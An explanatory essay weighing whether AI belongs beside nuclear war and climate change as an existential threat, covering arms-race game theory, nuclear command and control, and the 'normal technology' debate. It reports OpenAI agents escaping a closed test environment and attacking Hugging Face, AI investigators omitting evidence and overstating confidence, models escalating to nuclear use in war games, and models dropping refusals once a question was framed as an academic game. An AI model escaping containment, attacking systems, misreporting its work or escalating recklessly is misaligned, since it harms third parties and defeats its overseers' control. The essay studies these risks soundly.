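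Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build AGI carries the risk of losing control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI can be built faster without regard for safety, so a race favors the least careful developer. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. The researchers cite reports on the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 as evidence that AI systems already break the rules meant to constrain them. The incident shows that present systems can misbehave in harmful ways, but not that a superintelligence would try to take over.

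Hendrycks and colleagues explain why governments might accept this risk. Some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", and officials in an AI race might similarly accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

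Katzke and Futerman also warn of war and loss of control, but the other danger they describe is within the winning country. If an AI system could overpower a superpower's armed forces, the few people who controlled it could also overpower the rest of their own government. An American president, general or company executive might then be able to stage a coup and end the democracy that the country had raced to protect from China.

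They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and show that racing would then be more dangerous. Only a sudden leap in capability would give one state such an advantage, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. If China can steal American research, it can keep up and the United States gains no decisive lead, but preventing the theft gives China a stronger reason to attack.

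This also bears on Sears's argument that a threat to humankind is a threat to every state. Katzke and Futerman agree, but give an example in which a government would still take the risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they are about to build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, an outcome they consider just as bad. If they care only about national survival, they will go ahead. The way to change their decision is to reduce the 20% risk.

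Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The table shows the payoffs to one state, using their illustrative numbers arranged to match their description:

| This state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to judge how far the United States should trust China. But if racing is much worse than restraint for everyone, a state needs only modest confidence that its rival will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections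 could keep the peace.

The result depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism, the theory that states mainly try to protect themselves. Offensive realists hold that a state can never be sure how much power will keep it safe, so it tries to dominate the others when it can. Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in a 2019 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the idea that a decisive lead could replace anarchy, in which no authority rules over states, with a hierarchy led by the winner.

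For a state that wants dominance, winning the race alone might be worth more than mutual restraint. If its value in the table rises from 2 to 12, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and trust no longer helps. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state acts in its own interest and both end up worse off. Inspections would then need penalties severe enough to deter cheating. Even an ambitious state gains nothing from a system it can't control, but that will not restrain leaders who are confident they can control it.

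### Whether a faster race could be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption that speed makes the race dangerous. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She argues that states blunder into conflict mainly because they are uncertain about each other's capabilities and intentions. In her view, the most dangerous period is therefore the one before AGI, when everyone expects a powerful technology and nobody knows how close the others are, and ending that period sooner would leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake.

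Kreps also thinks AGI itself could help. She imagines governments using it to forecast how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions, and to warn leaders about consequences they had overlooked. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on how to test them. If both sides in a crisis got similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps's argument depends on moderate transparency, in which governments can follow their rivals' progress through published test results and computing power use. A race tends to destroy that transparency, since a state that reveals its progress helps its competitors. Kreps acknowledges this and suggests that states could open up step by step. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners. He notes that companies used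 to hold some models back for many months, while external testing now often takes days or weeks.

Kreps's argument is strongest if states fear each other more than they need to. Better information will reassure China if it wrongly believes that the United States is about to dominate it. But if China is right, better information will confirm its belief, and it will learn how little time it has left to act. So her argument counts against the dominance view only if AI would not let one state disarm another.

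### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

James Fearon, another political scientist writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume, disputes the claim that a lead in AI could let a state escape nuclear retaliation, and he means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI. He argues that a state would need either a first strike that destroyed essentially all of its opponent's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and that neither is likely.

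A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success. The country under threat could make the problem harder by using decoys, disconnecting its nuclear control systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or choosing its plans with the equivalent of a coin toss, which intelligence alone cannot predict. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.

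Missile defence faces similar problems. An opponent could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or add enough decoys to overwhelm the defence. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth would not let a state with AGI conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

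This protects only countries that have nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without them, or win a limited fight over land that a nuclear power did not consider vital. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they could have good reason to fear a state far ahead in AI. Some might respond by building a bomb.

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon relies too much on what people can now imagine. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence beyond human understanding, and they reply that being hard to imagine does not make a danger unlikely. They compare humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

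Fearon answers that if a superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, discussing policy is pointless because no policy could protect against it. He adds that racing for such power would not make sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. His argument is the stronger one on disarming a rival. The gorilla comparison is a reason for humility, but it does not explain how anyone would find the rival's submarines. Fearon says, however, that he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. His argument does not reduce that danger, because a country's nuclear deterrent is of little use against a system that its own scientists have lost control of.

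His countermeasures also take time. A state that discovered a weakness in its nuclear forces might need years to fix it, and its leaders would be nervous in the meantime. The volume's editors note that even if a disarming strike were technically impossible, leaders' belief that a rival was about to become capable of one could still cause a war. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely even then. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side thinks the other might strike first.

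## The view that AI matters mainly by making nuclear war more likely

The kind of crisis that worries Fearon could happen without superintelligence. A warning system might misread a radar signal, or a president might trust a computer's advice too much. Some scholars see this as the main reason to worry about AI. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that a preoccupation with AGI as an existential threat hides the dangers of existing AI systems. But they do link today's AI to one existential threat, because it could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

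### Sources of risk and risk factors

People who study existential risk distinguish the source of a catastrophe from a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take this distinction from the philosopher Toby Ord and apply it to AI. Their example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not destroy civilisation by itself but could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or invent worse ones.

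Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that AI was already becoming a risk factor in 2022. Rivalry over AI could raise the chance of war between the United States and China and draw money and attention away from other dangers. None of this requires AGI, though they accept that AGI could itself be a source of risk. Their paper describes plausible causal chains without measuring how likely each one is, and it mostly leaves out AI's benefits, so it can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

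Even a small increase in risk matters if it lasts. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5% a year, and AI raises it to 0.6%. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one nuclear war would rise from about 22% to about 26%. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones. AI's contribution to this risk requires nuclear weapons to exist, unlike the danger from an AI system that had escaped human control. If AI matters mainly because it makes nuclear war more likely, governments can deal with it largely through nuclear policy and don't need to treat it as a separate existential threat alongside nuclear war and climate change.

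### From early warning to retaliation

James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) is about how AI affects nuclear deterrence. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises the book as arguing that the careful signals that keep nuclear rivals from war could break down, because AI could leave leaders less time to decide and nobody can fully follow how the machines reason. Other scholars have traced several ways this might happen.

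Radars and satellites would detect the first signs of a nuclear attack. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that the United States is modernising its nuclear command system, which leaders use to receive warnings and send orders. AI could change how this system processes and checks information and presents it to leaders.

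Warning systems have raised serious false alarms before. The political scientist Nathan Orlando describes two in the journal *Survival*, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report. In October 1960 a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the rising moon. In September 1983 a Soviet system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles and did not pass on the warning.

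A better computer might have recognised the moon, but machine-learning systems learn from examples, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack. Garcia (2026) warns in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that such systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data. Even a very accurate system would have trouble with an event this rare, because all its alarms would be false unless someone attacked. If it checked for missiles every minute and wrongly reported an attack once in a million checks, it would raise a false alarm about every two years.

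Leaders may also have too little time to find out whether an alarm is real. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time to check a warning and choose a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled controls to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten. Orlando mentions a figure as low as three minutes. These are estimates for unfavourable cases, and a country with satellites that detect the heat of a launch may have longer. The time available also depends as much on the missile's route as on its software.

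AI could also hurry leaders by speeding up the conventional war around them. Garcia fears that they would feel compelled to approve a response before they understood what was happening. However, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation could also give leaders more time to think, by processing information and transmitting orders faster. But a government that expects its rival to move faster may not use the extra time to think.

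People also tend to trust computer output too readily, which is called automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues worry that officers in a crisis would defer to a machine over their own judgment. Erskine and Miller think chatbots make this worse because they sound as if they understand and deliberate, when they are producing statistically likely text. Petrov had reason to doubt a warning of five missiles, because that seemed too few for an opening move, but a chatbot might give an officer today a fluent explanation of why the number made sense.

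Attackers could exploit this trust. Horowitz and colleagues describe how false inputs can fool a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, into making a mistake with high confidence. An attacker could also tamper with the data a system learns from. And if hackers got into a nuclear command network only to spy, its owner might think they were trying to prevent retaliation. AI can also help defenders. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp mention American work on using AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack.

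AI could make a country doubt that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues explain that machine learning could search large amounts of data for traces of submarines and mobile launchers, and that unmanned vessels could follow the submarines.

Fearon argues that a disarming attack would probably fail, but a government that fears one may still keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, let local commanders fire them, or automate part of its response. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states with the least confidence in their second-strike capability to be the most willing to accept risky automation. A false alarm would then be most dangerous in those states.

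### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated conflicts, in rare cases to nuclear war. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive.

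Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games in which models could build reputations and deceive each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended move and then privately chose its actual move. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

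In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in the area of fighting. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic attack, the kind that would destroy an enemy's cities and long-range forces. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
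|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that resulted from accidents. Payne's game included random accidents that could turn a player's move into a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a smaller attack or a final warning. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

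No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which they chose about 7% of the time. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to back off in only a quarter of cases. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a safety test without a deadline would have made it look much more restrained than it was.

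The game's rules may explain part of this aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but none of the conditions for victory depended on the number of deaths. Payne also described one leader to the models as unpredictable and willing to take risks. No humans played under the same rules, so the 95% figure doesn't show that the models were more reckless than people would have been. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that newer models may behave differently.

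Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations written by experts, half of them crises that could escalate. They varied the country and wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats to use them were more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

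The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers while Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices between the two players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rewards for escalation could explain much of the remaining difference. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the setting clearly matters as well as the model.

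Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The inconsistency is harder to justify, because a president who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice.

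In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some language models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. They tested nine models in a game between two fictional countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons, so it can attack without fear of retaliation. Several of the models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

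These experiments show that today's models would be unreliable advisers on nuclear war, but they can't show how often leaders would ask for such advice or follow it. Armed forces might also give a model secret documents and special instructions, which could make it behave quite differently. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the form people will use.

### Whether humans would keep control

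AI Frontiers' commentary argues that a machine will not start a nuclear war, because political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to share that decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. The commentary adds that armed forces want AI mainly for fast-moving conventional wars, since nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets chosen in advance. This argument is weaker for mobile launchers and submarines, which AI might help to find.

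Governments have also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States did so in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

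Erskine and Miller conclude that there is very little desire anywhere to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are currently a low priority for the US Department of Defense. But a promise that a human will make the final decision still allows AI to influence what that human believes. The official US wording goes further and requires human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, but an officer could still approve a machine's assessment without having time to check it.

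Other states also cannot easily check whether a state is keeping its promise, because software is much easier to hide than missiles. Some states may have reasons to break it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. The interview treats the agreement between the United States and China as only a starting point.

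When a leader threatens nuclear war, an opponent may doubt that anyone would really give the order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne describes their earlier experiments, which suggest that automated threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A weak state that feared a disarming attack might find automation attractive, but it would give up the chance for someone like Petrov to stop a mistake.

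The AI Frontiers commentary warns that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but leaders who see AI as a contest with one winner would not accept being that far behind in AI. They may also misjudge what AI can do, just as European generals before the First World War wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. Pledges about who gives the launch order would do little about either problem.

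### Electricity and the climate

AI is also a risk factor for climate change, since data centres use electricity that often comes from fossil fuels. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030. It estimated that generating this electricity emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.5% of the world total from burning fuel. AI accounts for only part of these emissions, so its direct effect on the climate is small for now, though growing quickly.

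## The view that AI does not belong on the list

Some sceptics would take AI off the list of threats to humanity. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real existential risks, while extinction by AI is "a made-up risk". He likens it to aliens landing tomorrow. That comparison is weak because companies are working hard to make AI more capable, and no similar effort is making an alien landing more likely.

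A better case against including AI comes from people who accept that the technology is powerful and can do serious harm. They argue that AI has too many uses to count as a threat, that it will spread slowly enough for people to adapt, or that comparing it to nuclear war misdescribes the kind of harm it does.

### A technology with many uses

Nuclear weapons are made to destroy things or to threaten to destroy them, while AI has many other uses, such as translating documents, reading medical scans and recommending films. Economists call such a widely useful invention a general-purpose technology, and electricity is the standard example. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, which Sears recommended to his students, Michael Horowitz likened AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon. People don't list electricity beside nuclear war as an existential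 threat, although every missile silo depends on it. Someone who accepts Horowitz's comparison can still worry about AI-guided missiles, but will consider the missiles to be the threat.

The same reasoning counts against talk of an AI arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses an older definition by the scholar Wallace, which distinguishes arms races from states' normal efforts to improve their forces. The United States and China arguably meet one part of this definition, since they are rivals of roughly comparable strength whose defence policies depend on each other. But the article concludes that spending on AI was not high enough to qualify.

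The sums have grown since then. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) mentions capital expenditure of up to $9 trillion over five years, but he still draws the nuclear parallel. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He compares them with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for AI arms control. Because his parallel concerns how rivals behave, it can hold even if AI is nothing like a bomb.

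The general-purpose objection is also weaker than it seems. Nuclear technology generates electricity and treats cancer, but those uses don't make nuclear war less dangerous. Climate change is an even stronger counterexample, because fossil fuels have about as many uses as any technology and cause harm through ordinary peaceful use, without anyone intending it. If having many uses kept a technology's effects off the list, climate change would have to come off too.

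The objection does show that "AI" is a bad name for an entry. "Nuclear war" and "climate change" describe something going wrong, whereas "AI" is only a technology, like "uranium" or "coal". "Loss of control of AI" would match the other two better.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that accidents with civilian AI resemble accidents at nuclear power stations. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power. A country that ran its reactors carelessly would suffer most of the harm itself, and in many countries fear of accidents turned the public against the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have no straightforward reason to compete by neglecting AI safety.

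Their comparison works for a faulty medical program, which harms patients where doctors use it. It works less well for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, if the agent can reach computers abroad. Even nuclear power was not entirely local, since the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though they agree it is a concern, so they do not answer those who fear that AI could disarm a rival or set off a nuclear war.

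Nuclear power is also an example of an industry that improved its own safety. Ferguson notes that after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, every American nuclear utility joined a new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In June 2026, he found nothing comparable for AI.

### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Whether AI resembles nuclear technology is a separate question from whether nuclear history is useful to people who govern AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the literature on the second question. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She read titles, abstracts and introductions to select works, and checked the reference lists of those she chose.

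She kept 43 works. Each was mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged with a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. She left out works that proposed only to extend existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons. The 43 fall into four groups:

| Subject | Nuclear precedent | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control | Do not leave safety work until the last moment, because secrets leak and rivals stay close behind |
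| Strategy between states | Deterrence and non-proliferation | Rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms control treaties | Inspectors may find it easier to check chips than software |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set threshold |

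Hatz found that these researchers mostly agree with the general-purpose objection. They tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though many see a danger of arms races in military AI. They also list other differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is hard to detect and monitor. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. And no event has produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

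Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful despite these differences. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, as in the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The United States presented this plan in 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But because governments once seriously discussed such a plan, it is easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

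Many researchers have considered an "IAEA for AI", and most stress how badly the model fits. Hatz counts this as a success for the analogy, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. That is reasonable, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, since it counts as a success whether it provides a policy to copy or a warning.

Hatz's selection rules also limit what can be concluded from her review. She looked for works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so work by a scholar who found the history irrelevant and wrote about something else would not be among the 43. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but it is not evidence that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and Hatz does not present it as such.

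In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are widely known and other countries can match the best systems within months. Some works in Hatz's review propose advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, since they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and once a company releases a trained model, hardware controls may do little to stop it from spreading. If AI can endanger humanity, these differences make the danger harder to control, so they are a poor reason to take AI off the list.

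### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also claim that people can stay in control of it throughout. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

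"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing new AI methods from turning them into useful products and from people adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow. Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

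Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be careful about adopting such programs.

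Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same caution would protect people from a system with the wrong goals. Philosophers imagine an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system so much power without trying it on smaller jobs first. If a robot robbed a shop when sent to fetch paperclips, people would stop using it before giving it more power. They also recommend ordinary engineering controls, such as giving a program access only to what it needs and shutting it down automatically when something goes wrong.

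Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk because they think research might show the true risk to be zero. In this respect they see it as similar to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or not, and better measurements settled the matter. By contrast, no amount of observation now will reveal whether leaders will start a nuclear war in ten years' time.

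This distinction is useful, but it gives no reason to relax before the research is done. When the risk from YR4 was speculative, astronomers pointed telescopes at it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, though they oppose restricting who can build powerful AI in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, disputes in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that anyone can separate out "speculative" risks and give them lower priority.

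### What happened in 2026

Economic news in the first part of 2026 fitted the prediction of slow change fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their May essay, agreed with them about jobs. He noted that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Young workers may be an exception. Ferguson cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that found falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, though critics blame other causes, such as interest rates.

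Thompson found Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's dangers less convincing. In reply, they conceded that although their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may take years to introduce an AI system, while a criminal can use one against the hospital the day it becomes available. They argue instead that defenders can use AI too. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed unaided people for years, and their free availability helped those who fix the weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time in the early days of the internet, and that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

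Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment without internet access and attacked Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), outside investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents were involved, of which some 700 joined the attack. The agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files.

The incident is awkward for the normal-technology view because Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, not its development. Hugging Face had not adopted these agents or agreed to let them into its systems. The harm occurred during a test, the stage at which they expect developers to discover bad behaviour before it matters. They could fairly reply that the test did reveal the behaviour, that the closed environment was badly built, and that the attack came nowhere near endangering civilisation. Still,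 slow adoption by hospitals and banks did not protect a company that the agents could reach over the internet.

The investigation is also relevant to their claim that better AI will make deception easier to detect. The investigators used AI agents to help analyse the records, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. The major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

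Narayanan has continued to defend the theory, including in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), but with an explicit limit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said in July that the theory holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously. He and Kapoor have also offered evidence that it has not happened yet. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 article on two case studies, titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two case studies are limited evidence, and the field moves so fast that the finding may soon be out of date.

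With that limit, the theory no longer contradicts the people who worry most about superintelligence, because they expect such a break. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes the related point that gradual effects at first do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies such as electricity, which could not improve itself.

Slow adoption helps only if governments use the time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include testing the cyber defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biological material that terrorists might use. They concede that the American federal government had done little of this by May 2026. A danger can stay on the list for a long time even if it develops slowly, as climate change has, because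 governments have had decades of warning and emissions have continued.

### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, two scholars linked to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objected to the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, they argue that people who made this comparison had the wrong nuclear danger in mind. They write that equating AI with the sudden effects of nuclear explosions relies on an early Cold War picture of nuclear war and leaves out what scientists later learned about its slower effects on the whole planet.

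Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack propose nuclear winter as a better comparison, because its harm would spread in uncertain steps, each depending on how societies reacted to the one before. It would reach even countries that had not been bombed. They think AI already disrupts societies through similar chains of effects. Their examples are disinformation that creates distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and mass-produced fake media that weaken democratic debate.

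They also object to the older comparison because of how it might affect decisions. They blame all-or-nothing thinking for some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. A government that expects AI to bring either total victory or total ruin will focus on the moment when someone builds superintelligence, may accept great risks to get there first, and will see partial measures as pointless.

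If the danger is a cascade, partial measures are worth taking. A country that cannot prevent a war between two others can still store food. Similarly, it could make sure that its power stations can run without AI, or that its banks don't all rely on the same model. As a precedent for such shared reliance, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows and had the same weaknesses.

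The analogy is less helpful on prevention. The surest way to avoid a nuclear winter is to avoid the nuclear war that would cause it, so a government that took the comparison literally would still put most of its effort into stopping one sudden event. Polarisation and distrust have no such trigger and build up over years, which makes them more like climate change. The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) contrasts the destruction from nuclear winter, which would take months or years, with the effects of climate change, which take decades and centuries.

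The evidence for the cascade is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) and concluded in 2024 that political misinformation was not an AI problem. They take slow, widespread harms from AI seriously, including inequality and the erosion of trust, but think these are unlikely to become existential. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagrees, and distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken economic and political structures.

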